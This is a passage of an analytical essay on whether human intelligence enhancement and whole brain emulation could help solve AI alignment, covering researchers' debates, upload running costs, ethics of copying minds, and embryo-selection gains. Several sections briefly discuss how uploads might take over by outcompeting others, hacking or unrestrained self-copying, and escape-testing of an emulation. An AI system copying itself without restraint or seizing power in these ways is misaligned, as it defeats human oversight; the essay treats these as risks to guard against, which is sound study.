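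Muehlhauser doubted it. He thought people in the 130 to 170 IQ range could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they were trying to solve the right problems and weren't racing against people with the easier task of building unfriendly AI. He disagrees with Dai less than it seems, because the race shortens the time available. Someone who accepts Muehlhauser's figures and expects AGI in ten years should conclude that today's researchers will fail unless something delays it.

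His more damaging objection was that if normal smart people couldn't solve the problem in that time, the likely reason was a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves predictably beyond an IQ of about 140. He knew too many people with high IQs who would be happy with an AI that made the universe as complex as possible, in a technical sense of complexity unrelated to anyone's welfare.

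For the same reason, he did not expect a large benefit from smarter people being more likely to recognise the danger of AGI and act sensibly. He also agreed that enhancement would make designers' understanding more important in AI development relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge. This should favour safety, since designers who understand a system can control it better, but he expected the effect to be too small to change the outcome.

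The last consideration was that researchers working on Friendly AI might keep an enhancement technique to themselves. Muehlhauser thought this would be very hard unless the technique had some drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, that only people devoted to the cause would accept. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because restricting it seems largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Enhancement therefore has to be beneficial even when AI developers can become smarter too.

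Muehlhauser asked whether a team with an IQ of 150 could build Friendly AI. One commenter thought it was more important to ask how often such a team would wrongly believe it had succeeded, and whether a team with an IQ of 200 would make that mistake less often.

### What studies of very able people show

Research on exceptional ability gives some support to the idea that more intelligence keeps helping. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 with a plan to follow more than 5,000 talented people for 50 years. Researchers found most of the groups by giving seventh-graders the SAT, which is meant for students several years older, because a test for their own age would have been too easy to separate the very able from the exceptionally able.

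Gifted students in long-term studies later earn doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the rate of the general population, according to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, which also reports no apparent threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a PhD rate 50 times that of the general population for students from talent searches. These figures depend heavily on how strictly researchers select the students.

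These are correlations, and talented children may also get better teaching, more encouragement and more useful friends. Career success is only a rough guide to the ability to solve a problem that has defeated everyone else. *What Happened to the Participants of the Math Olympiad 1971?* raises the possibility that differences in performance among the ablest students have little to do with their later careers, though it examines only one winning team. Nobody in these studies was beyond the natural range of human intelligence, so we can only guess whether the trend would continue for someone much more intelligent than von Neumann.

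*Improving Gifted Talent Development* also repeats an estimate that about 100 scientists have together saved more than 5.5 billion lives through advances such as penicillin, the measles vaccine and the chlorination of water. If that is even roughly right, a few exceptional researchers can matter enormously. But the estimate credits each discovery to the people who made it first, and others would probably have made many of them a few years later.

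The evidence on rationality is less encouraging. Muehlhauser cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who has found that more intelligent people are better at some kinds of reasoning but hardly less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believe. Expertise doesn't seem to reduce bias much either. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study in which physicians and patients chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Both groups' preferences varied markedly depending on whether the researchers described the same results as chances of survival or death.

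Muehlhauser's one hopeful sign was that atheism seemed to keep rising with IQ above 140. A reader checked the study he linked and found it showed only that the most eminent scientists were less religious than other scientists. Muehlhauser replied that he had more evidence but would need many hours to track it down.

Still, intelligence and rationality are related. Another commenter argued that a pill that raised everyone's IQ by 50 points wouldn't by itself make the world more rational, but that people who had taken it would learn more from a course in clear thinking. If so, enhancement needs to come with training, and nobody has shown that the training works. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes wisdom and good judgement in its definition of intelligence, but acknowledges that a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase, so in practice enhancement means raising IQ.

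### A problem that allows one attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the commenter's question about false confidence central to their own case for enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argued that alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are not intelligent enough for their belief that they have solved it to be good evidence that they have. They gave the example of alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves for centuries into thinking they knew how to turn lead into gold, even though knowing how ought to feel different from merely thinking you know.

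Suppose one proposed design in ten is safe, and a team approves nine in ten of the safe designs but also two in ten of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 designs, it approves 9 safe ones and 18 unsafe ones, so only a third of the designs it approves are safe. If a second team approves the same share of safe designs but only one in 100 of the unsafe ones, about 91 per cent of the designs it approves are safe. Both teams start with equally good designs, so the improvement comes entirely from rejecting more of the unsafe ones.

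Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers will need to get the theory right in advance, since there may be no second attempt at superintelligence. They point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects plain. They suggest that people one or two steps more intelligent than Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and correct for it. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident.

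This is the weakest step in their case. Einstein is a good example of foresight, but he was not free of overconfidence, since he spent his last decades on a unified theory that never worked. Stanovich's findings also give little reason to expect people with higher IQs to be less prone to defending their own ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that this habit would fade at some level of intelligence beyond the present human range, but nobody has observed people at that level.

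tsvibt made a more general argument from the same starting point. People who are trying to build AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure, while people who are trying to make it safe may get only one attempt at the system that matters. Foresight is therefore worth more to the second group, and extra intelligence should help it more. The advantage would shrink if AGI itself turned out to need difficult new ideas, because smarter people would supply those as well. Alignment researchers also learn a good deal from experiments on weaker systems, so their work is not all a single attempt.

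There are also fewer ways to reach a good outcome than a bad one. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making nuclear material melt down is much easier than getting usable power from it. In tsvibt's view, the world lacks the ideas needed for good outcomes, and coming up with more ideas takes more brainpower.

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, started from almost the same premise and were much more worried by it. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Killing is easier because a life depends on many conditions, and removing just one can end it. As science advances, more people gain the means to kill millions, and in a large enough population some of them will want to. Persson and Savulescu concluded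 that until someone finds a biological way to make people more moral, cognitive enhancement will make this danger worse by speeding up science.

Persson and Savulescu did not want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, because it might be needed to find ways to enhance people morally. Fenton had made much the same point in *The perils of failing to enhance*, a reply to their earlier work. John Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement would have to consist largely of cognitive enhancement.

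Everyone except Harris accepts that it is easier to do harm than good, so the disagreement is about what extra intelligence adds. If people can already cause a given disaster, as is roughly the case with nuclear weapons, making them smarter adds little to the danger and may add a lot to the defence. By contrast, nobody can yet build a superintelligence, so making people smarter could bring both dangerous and safe superintelligence closer.

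### Smarter decisions about AI

Enhanced people might lower the risk even if they didn't solve alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that treaties, government policies and professional rules are also hard to get right, and that smarter people would have a better chance. Medicine and technology would also advance faster, leaving less excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI.

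tsvibt developed this last idea further. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, nobody would need to gamble on AGI to do it. A richer society could also spare more effort for watching AI developers and negotiating with other countries. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum did not believe that developers were making AGI because of a shortage of clever people. They are making it because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and better at solving problems than the smartest human. This seems right about the developers' motives. It is less of an answer to the point about excuses, since a company that promises to cure cancer gets public support that it might not get if people were already curing it.

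Smarter AI developers might also be more afraid of what they were building. tsvibt compared the risk to a needle that has just been in the arm of someone with HIV. The virus is invisible, but people who understand infection recoil from the needle. A researcher who understood AI risk equally well might find it just as hard to ignore. Developers would also find it harder to keep up their morale if there were many people obviously smarter and better informed than them, and nearly all of those people said AGI was too dangerous to build. tsvibt conceded that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, particularly when their income depends on it.

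*HIA and X-risk part 2* identifies a gap in the argument that enhancement would improve government. Regulating AI may depend less on difficult ideas than on explaining the danger to many people and giving them time to take it in. Most of the voters and politicians who would have to support regulation, however well drafted, are already alive and will get little or no enhancement.

### The reversal test

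Somebody who accepts all these uncertainties might decide that it is safer to leave human intelligence as it is. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to examine that kind of judgement. They were worried about status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. In one study they cite, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, about 60 per cent preferred the combination they already had, and under 6 per cent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58 per cent preferred to keep it, and under 6 per cent wanted the more reliable service at its higher price.

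The test applies to anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad. If they think decreasing it would also be bad, they believe the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. A quantity that can take many values will have few such peaks, so it would be surprising if the present value happened to be one. They then need to explain why it is, and if they can't, they have reason to suspect their own bias.

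There is sometimes a good reason to leave a trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would have no obvious benefit, and buildings, vehicles and clothes are designed for people's current height. Bostrom and Ord considered four reasons not to raise intelligence: that evolution has already found the best level, that the change would cost too much, that it would be too risky, and that there is no duty to create better-off people in place of others. They rejected all four. For instance, evolution had to keep babies' heads small enough to pass through the birth canal, but modern obstetrics has relaxed that limit.

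tsvibt applied the test to AI in three steps. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. It is not very plausible that the present level is the best one for existential risk. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. tsvibt added that this is not actually a proof.

Dai's curve gives a reason to reject the first step. A species that isn't intelligent enough to build superintelligence can't build an unsafe one, so a person can consistently hold that lower intelligence would reduce the risk from AI and higher intelligence would increase it. That person passes the test because they aren't claiming that the present level is ideal. Bostrom and Ord allowed for such answers, giving the example of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits and seems to think they already have too much.

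Their reply about the harms of transition also works less well for AI. They argued that these harms would occur only once, while the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent. But even if a smarter world would be safer in the long run, a transition that made an AI catastrophe more likely could end humanity before it got there. They also accepted, in a footnote, that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. That caveat may apply to a gain of 50 IQ points, which is more than three standard deviations.

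Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argued that Bostrom and Ord had missed another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

Bostrom and Ord had a second version of the argument for people who still prefer to leave things alone. In it, a poison gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, so everyone takes a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people are about to become smarter than they were originally. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without the poison, so anyone who would let the poison disappear should approve of enhancement too.

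The story illustrates well that people judge a change differently when it happens by itself. It is less clear that it settles anything about AI, because it leaves AI out. Someone who believed that the recovery would bring dangerous AI forward by 20 years would have a reason to hesitate, though they would presumably look for a way to slow AI down before using the poison. But the reversal test does rule out treating the present level of intelligence as safe simply because it is the present one.

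### Whether enhanced people would have good goals

One of Dai's readers objected that getting super-smart people to reduce AI risk is itself an alignment problem, because they might speed up AI instead or do nothing about the risk.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" in a way that AI is not. Enhanced researchers would need only enough extra ability to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, so they would not have to stay sane while growing into vast superintelligences themselves. If a modest increase is enough, this also removes much of the concern about insanity that Yudkowsky raised in 2008.

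Some very intelligent people are also very altruistic, and people's long experience of judging one another gives them at least a chance of telling who is kind. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems, which can produce kind words for reasons unlike a human's.

But people with human goals may still work on the wrong problem. The people now racing to build AGI have human brains and emotions, and many say they are worried about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that a team of enhanced researchers could have the usual conflicting interests and bad incentives, and that these would matter far more in a group trying to build a superintelligence. They also thought it reasonable to fear that such a group would try to seize power. They expected these problems to be manageable if the researchers were visibly altruistic from the start, became more intelligent slowly, and worked in a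 well-designed institution.

Those conditions apply to a selected team, not to everyone else who would become smarter if enhancement were open to all. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese proposed that regulators first allow cognitive enhancement only for researchers trying to develop safe and effective moral enhancement. Once that existed, anyone else who wanted to be smarter would have to accept moral enhancement too. The proposal depends on the first researchers succeeding, and on no other country or company offering cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement.

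Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "very uncertain" that enhancing people to solve alignment would work. They are not experts in biotechnology, but they have spoken to researchers in the field who see promising approaches. They do not expect enhanced people to win a race against AI companies. They think a large number of such people would need years or decades, after a halt to AI development, to have a chance of solving alignment. Carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might help to produce them sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares currently find enhancement the most promising option, but they recommend that humanity invest in several options that do not depend on building more powerful AI.

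## The case for uploading human minds

An enhanced researcher would still be one person, working at the speed of a biological brain. Uploading might remove both limits, because people could copy an upload and run it on faster hardware. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, brought thirty researchers together to consider the idea. Its report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes uploading as a way to get software that is human-aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains". *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports that a group at the next year's workshop hoped for entities that would be "aligned by default".

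Supporters have proposed four uses for uploads: running alignment researchers at high speed, copying trusted people, improving an upload into a superintelligence, and studying one as a working example of human values. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder argued that the case for each is weak, and that AGI will probably arrive before uploads. Not every objection applies to every use. Running costs, for instance, matter much more for running thousands of copies than for studying one upload.

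### Running alignment researchers faster

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon explained how uploads could help in an arms race. Competitors racing to build AGI have a reason to neglect safety, and the leader can be careful only while its lead lasts. The United States was about four years ahead of anyone else in building the atomic bomb. If the leader in AI had a similar lead and could run uploads at a thousand times human speed, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before a rival caught up.

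The time available to uploads is the length of the lead multiplied by their speed, so a four-year lead at five times human speed gives only 20 years. The leader must also have uploads from the start of its lead to get all of that time.

Computers would seem slow to a fast upload. Salamon thought this would help, since uploads would speed up whenever computers did, and so could keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. But it would also make experiments tedious, because at a thousand times human speed, a month-long training run would feel like 83 years. Very fast uploads would therefore be most useful for theory, whereas much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on AI models.

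*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan for uploading human minds by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. The organiser of the discussion, jacobjacob, saw uploading as an alternative to slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, because uploaded researchers would run faster. OpenAI was then hoping to build an automated alignment researcher, and jacobjacob thought an upload might offer a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

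Readers disagreed about whether more time would be enough. One thought that a community of ordinary researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years if it was solvable. Another expected them to settle on a plausible-sounding wrong answer and kill everyone when the time was up. Yudkowsky and Soares came to favour enhancement because of the same worry about false confidence, which running uploaded people faster does not remove.

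A more basic problem is that the first uploads might not learn. Dalrymple said that an upload made by any process he knew of probably couldn't form memories. One commenter pointed out that people solve hard problems over days and weeks, as their brains change. GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, could already handle many tasks that need only a quick answer.

Another participant suggested that if an International Mathematical Olympiad winner were uploaded just before the exam, the upload might still do well even if it couldn't learn. The commenter replied that the student had done most of the important learning in the months beforehand. Similarly, an upload of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn would know a great deal of string theory but wouldn't write groundbreaking new papers. AI models have become much better at mathematics since then, so an upload that couldn't learn would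 now be even less useful.

Dalrymple thought that an upload unable to form new memories could still do research if people can divide the work into pieces that each take only a short burst of thought, an idea known as factored cognition. He was very unsure whether research can be divided this way. Even if uploads could learn normally, he doubted that they would save the world, which was part of the reason he was not pursuing uploading himself.

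### What an upload would cost to run

djbinder made a rough estimate of the running cost, with help from Claude on the calculations. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A straightforward simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, at about eight arithmetic operations per update. That comes to roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations of the right kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 chips. Moving the data in and out of memory fast enough would take at least twice as many.

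Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 per cent of the updates change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it would run 10 to 50 times more efficiently. Memory is then the main constraint, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse, active or not. With the extra data an upload needs in order to learn, this comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one upload would need about 40,000 chips. If researchers can leave out many of the weakest synapses, about 20,000 might be enough. At $2 per chip per hour, running an upload on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

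The upload's speed is limited because all the chips have to finish one step of the simulation before any can start the next. Each step covers 100 microseconds of the brain's activity, and the chips need about 11 microseconds just to calculate what the neurons do. They have 20 microseconds per step at five times human speed, but only 10 at ten times human speed, which is too short. An hour of the upload's thought therefore costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that djbinder assumed for a senior professional.

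The limit of five times human speed applies to 20,000 chips. With twice as many, each chip would have half as many neurons to simulate, so the upload could perhaps run twice as fast for the same cost per hour of thought. But at 100 times human speed, the chips would have one microsecond per step, which is about how long it takes one chip to message another and get a reply, so Salamon's thousandfold speed-up would need very different hardware.

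The result depends most on how much data each synapse needs and how many synapses researchers can safely leave out. Nobody has used a biologically detailed simulation to test how many can be left out. Faster processors would not reduce the number of chips, but chips with four times the memory at the same price would cut the cost of an upload at human speed to about a quarter. In the 2023 discussion, a commenter estimated from the size of GPT-4 that a single upload would need 1.2 million older chips and about $30 billion of hardware. The two estimates are very far apart, but under either one, using an upload as a researcher would be extremely expensive.

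At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation is economically viable only if it costs no more than AGI. That is the right standard for a business, but a government facing a catastrophe might pay much more. On djbinder's figures, running one upload at five times human speed for a year costs about $350 million. If the upload never sleeps, it works as many hours as 22 full-time employees, who would cost less than $9 million. The extra money buys 22 years of one person's work within a single year, which could be worth it if alignment depends on a few exceptional people and there is very little time left.

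A compressed upload could be much cheaper. Developers might train a smaller neural network to imitate the full simulation, a method called distillation. djbinder cited Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match the brain's cognitive work, which is up to a thousand times less than the detailed simulation needs. If the cost fell by a factor of 1,000, an upload would cost $40 an hour, less than the professional costs.

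Imitating a person's next few seconds of behaviour may be fairly easy, but capturing how their beliefs and plans develop over years is much harder, and the distilled network might have to learn this from very long runs of the full upload. Each year of the upload's experience would cost between $70 million and $350 million. djbinder did not find a way to estimate how well distillation would work, but expected purpose-built AI to outperform even a compressed upload, since brains did not evolve to run efficiently on computers. Compression could also change the person's values, which were the reason for choosing an upload over an AI.

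### Copying trusted people

Other supporters care more about the number of uploads than their speed. If there are a few people whom everyone would trust with critical work, copies of them could do all of it. Foresight's 2023 report mentions overseeing AI systems as one possible job. Another is rating a model's answers so that developers can use the ratings to train it.

Copies would also be easier to test than ordinary people. Developers could save a person's mind at one moment, restart it in thousands of different situations and see what it did in each. Salamon suggested that an organisation could then place uploads in carefully designed roles and predict their behaviour far better than any employer can now. Copies of one person might also cooperate more easily. But every copy would share the original's blind spots, just as copies of an AI researcher do.

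By djbinder's estimates, only a few copies of uploaded minds could run. According to a forecast djbinder used, the world will have computing power equal to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, and 1 per cent of that could run about 20 uploads. The chips for one upload could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Ordinary people with AI tools, who are available now, could also do much of the oversight.

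djbinder doubted that an upload would be more trustworthy than an AI in any case. Researchers can see far more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and developers will have put much more effort into designing and testing them. Even a perfect copy of a good person might behave badly in circumstances no human has ever faced.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first detailed roadmap for emulation in 2008, argued for uploads in the 2023 discussion on the grounds that people roughly understand how human minds work and what serious problems in them look like. He argued that an upload that failed would usually fail in a familiar human way. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI added that the behaviour of the many living humans is evidence of how an upload would behave, if the emulation is faithful.

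Sandberg and Thiergart have the better argument about ordinary situations, where people are used to judging one another. That experience is a poor guide to what someone would do after being uploaded, when they could make a million copies of themselves. Salamon warned that copies of a single person could take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. An organisation that relied on copies of one person would need to prevent this, even if the original person had never shown any interest in power.

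### Whether the copy would be the same person

Sandberg's argument assumes that the copy is accurate, and small errors could matter a great deal. djbinder pointed to how easily chemistry changes people. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory, and a tiny difference in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. Yet people can lose a large amount of brain tissue and still think and speak.

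djbinder concluded that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is fairly robust, while the processes by which it learns and changes are delicate. An upload with small errors in those processes might seem normal at first and then gradually turn into someone else, like a person who has taken a drug for years. With larger errors, it might be "effectively drunk or insane" from the start.

These errors would be hard to detect because scanning destroys the original's brain, so developers couldn't compare the upload with the original over several months. They could use interviews and tests from before the scan, which would show whether the upload started out right but not how the person would have changed. They could also restart the upload from a saved state every week, before it had time to drift far, but then it would forget everything it had learned that week and be little better than an upload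 without memory.

Sandberg was more optimistic because researchers could check whether the upload's responses had the same causes as a biological brain's. He also suspected that the simplest way to imitate a human mind in many different situations is to be one.

Uploading also raises the philosophical question of whether the upload is the original person or somebody new with the same memories. *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, an excerpt from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, answers a closely related question in its title. One reader of the excerpt was not much troubled, and thought having an AI simulate their memories and personality after they died would be the next best thing to staying alive.

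Whether the original survives doesn't matter for reducing AI risk, as long as the copy has the same abilities and character. But it affects who would volunteer. A commenter in the 2023 discussion expected the volunteers to be very unusual people and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that astronauts and mountaineers also risk their lives, and that someone dying of cancer would have little to lose. The first commenter pointed out that astronauts expect to come home, whereas scanning is certain to kill the volunteer. Developers would have to find people who accept this, are good enough at the work to be worth copying, and are trustworthy enough to copy.

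### Improving an upload into a superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal is to make an upload gradually more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence. Since it would start with human values, its makers would only need to keep those values intact as it improved. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mainly objects that partial progress would help AI developers, but accepts that a true upload could make itself more intelligent and then somehow stop AI from killing everyone.

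Salamon explained why such improvement might be possible. Evolution improved brains by trying variations, and people could do the same with uploads much faster by changing their biology or education. They could immediately copy a successful variation to every available computer. They could also discard failures and return to an earlier version, which nobody can do with a living brain.

But Salamon compared the brain to badly organised software and warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. If a small change in chemistry can alter someone's personality, a change that makes them far more intelligent could alter it much more. djbinder thought the effects of such changes would probably be harder to understand than those of changing an AI whose structure the developers control. The process would also have the same weakness as a chain of AI systems that each align the next.

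Values could also change without anyone editing them. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou argued that a successful emulation starts with human values, but that natural selection could then act on a population of uploads. Suppose one upload in 100 is willing to copy itself without restraint and doubles in number every month, while the other 99 double once a year. After a year there are 4,096 copies of the first upload and 198 of all the others. The least restrained upload then makes up 95 per cent of the population, whose values are very different even though no individual has changed its mind. According to Rao's report, Avramidou's answer is that people can shape the environment in which uploads live and so influence which behaviour succeeds. In this example, strict limits on copying would be enough to prevent the change.

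The proposal also depends on what everyone else does. Salamon did not think a world with uploads would be stable, since uploaded researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. Unless they stopped all such research, uploads would be a step towards AGI. djbinder thought developers would have to stop improving ordinary AI and wait for uploads to catch up, even though AI would be cheaper and easier to improve. That seemed unlikely without a global moratorium.

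### An upload as a working example of human values

The least demanding proposal is to study an upload instead of employing it. Alignment researchers want AI to have human values but understand only partly what those values are or how the brain produces them. With an upload, they could observe every simulated neuron while the person made a moral decision, then change one thing and run the decision again. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes this as the special advantage of emulation, which combines the biological realism of a brain with the ease of manipulating a computer model.

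Cost is less of a problem here because researchers need only a few uploads. They would need more than one because a single volunteer's values might be unrepresentative. But djbinder doubted that researchers needed any uploads. Language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people or study them in experiments without killing them.

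Some people hope to discover what humans would value after thinking about it for a very long time. An upload could in principle do that thinking, but small errors in the upload would have so long to accumulate that accuracy is harder to achieve and to check for this use than for any other.

djbinder is right that language models know a great deal about what people value. A model can know this without caring about it, though, and an upload might reveal how a brain turns knowledge of other people's feelings into concern for them. But researchers may not need a complete upload to find out. At the 2024 workshop, Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio proposed studying the neural circuits behind social instincts, which could produce results long before anyone emulated a whole brain. Others at the workshop favoured "lo-fi" emulation, which trains AI on recordings of brain activity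 and behaviour instead of copying the brain's structure in detail. One participant, Catalin Mitelut, is using such methods to model what rodents find rewarding. This research may well help with alignment, but it is a better argument for neuroscience than for uploading anyone.

### The ethics of copying minds

An accurate upload would probably be conscious. At the 2023 workshop, Robert Long said uploads are a comparatively easy case in deciding which AI systems deserve moral concern, because they are so similar to humans. If uploads are conscious, many of the things that would make them useful would be seriously wrong.

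In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation named Emma, whom a company makes from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks Emma into believing she has escaped, to see whether she will harm anyone. When she makes a choice it doesn't like, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values survive. She does office work best when she thinks she has just had a holiday, so the company keeps returning her to that state.

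Bradley and Saad identified ten ways the company probably wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many copies of her and makes her suffer. It also deceives, brainwashes and spies on her, confines her, limits her abilities, makes her work without pay and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Several of these resemble advantages Salamon listed, such as testing a person repeatedly from the same saved state.

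The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or could be if it gave her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answered that being generous to someone does not generally excuse wronging them, and that pleasure for the final version of Emma does not benefit the copies the company deleted along the way. The company also cannot easily plead self-defence, because it created the danger by making her.

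Emma spends about ten million subjective years in one stage of testing before her first limited release. At djbinder's lowest central price, that would cost about $700 trillion, so mistreatment on this scale would be possible only if emulation became vastly cheaper. Cheap uploads could create other problems. The economist Robin Hanson predicted that most of them would be copies of the most productive people and would work long hours for subsistence wages, though without pain, hunger or disease.

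Unlike Emma, a researcher could agree to the treatment before being uploaded. The upload would remember agreeing to surveillance, to tests that involve deception, and even to having its memory reset. That would make a large moral difference, but it is not clear that a promise by the original should bind every copy. A copy might reasonably change its mind on learning that it was the one its makers were about to delete. If the makers respected that, they would also have to let uploads refuse tests or leave the project, and would lose some of the control that was supposed to make uploads safe.

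Bradley and Saad recommended delaying the development of such minds until people have resolved these problems, though they did not claim that ethical alignment is impossible. A developer who followed that advice during an arms race would lose some of the lead that Salamon wanted to use for safety.

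## How soon enhanced people or uploads could arrive

Uploading and enhancement are both far behind AI. In late 2026, parents can buy a few extra IQ points for a future child, and nobody has a complete emulation of even a worm. An approach that arrives only after someone has built a superintelligence can't make building it safer.

Estimates of lead time often stop at the year when a technology first works. After that, enhanced children would have to grow up, and the enhanced people or uploads would still need time to solve a hard problem.

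### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of the main enhancement methods already on sale. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and choose an embryo to transfer to the womb. A testing company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. These scores aim to predict traits ranging from heart disease to intelligence. Live Science (2026) named Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that offer this kind of selection.

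The usual calculation of what embryo selection can achieve comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). Shulman worked on the paper as a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), though MIRI is best known for its work on Friendly AI.

Children of the same parents differ genetically because each gets a random half of each parent's DNA. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. If genes account for about half of that variance, and half of the genetic variance is found among siblings, then the variance in siblings' genetic potential is about 56. That gives a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points, the figure Shulman and Bostrom assumed for a couple's embryos.

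Choosing the best embryo is then like drawing several numbers from a bell curve and keeping the highest. On average, the highest of two draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of ten is 1.54, and the highest of 100 is 2.51. Multiplying by 7.5 gives gains of 4.2, 11.5 and 18.8 IQ points. Going from two embryos to ten adds about 7 points, and going from ten to 100 adds about 7 more.

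These figures assume that the score predicts genetic potential perfectly. With a real score, the gain shrinks in proportion to the score's accuracy, which is its correlation with true genetic potential among siblings. An accuracy of 0.5 gives half the gain.

The accuracy of a genetic score for intelligence has to be measured by comparing siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how some early studies confused the direct effects of genes with other influences, such as family wealth. A score can pick up variants that happen to be common in well-off groups, and these don't help parents predict which of their own embryos would be cleverer.

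The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* makes the sceptical case. It reports that the polygenic scores of the time explained 4.9 per cent of the variance in IQ, and that any score of this type could explain at most 14 per cent within families. In a simulation using the higher figure, selecting from ten embryos produced a gain of 6 IQ points. The lower figure implies a gain of about 3.6 points.

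Researchers at a company that sells a newer score have since tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Siblings whose scores differed by one standard deviation differed on average by 0.36 standard deviations on a 13-question reasoning test. That implies a gain of 5.8 points from selecting among ten embryos, close to the sceptic's ceiling. The researchers argued that the real effect is larger because such a short test measures ability poorly. Their correction for this raises the effect to 0.46 and the implied gain to 7.4 points.

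The correction makes sense, since genes affect a person's ability, not their luck on a short test. But the company won't publish the details of how it builds the score, so outsiders can't reproduce its accuracy. The table shows the gain in IQ points each score implies.

| Number of embryos | Perfect score | Company's score, corrected for test error | Earlier published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
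| 10 | 11.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 12.1 | 5.9 |

Many couples won't reach the middle row, because ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number for IVF. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. Among African American children, the company's score kept about two-thirds of its effect. For comparison, The Infinitesimal cites an average difference of 8 points when the same person takes two IQ tests 30 days apart.

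A small average gain can still increase the number of exceptionally able people. If a million average couples each chose the best of ten embryos using the company's score, about 140 of the children would have IQs above 160, compared with 32 without selection. But the average gain of 7 points is far less than the 30 or 50 that supporters of strong enhancement want. Shulman and Bostrom also expected selection alone to have less than drastic effects over the next 50 years.

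### Lab-grown eggs and repeated selection

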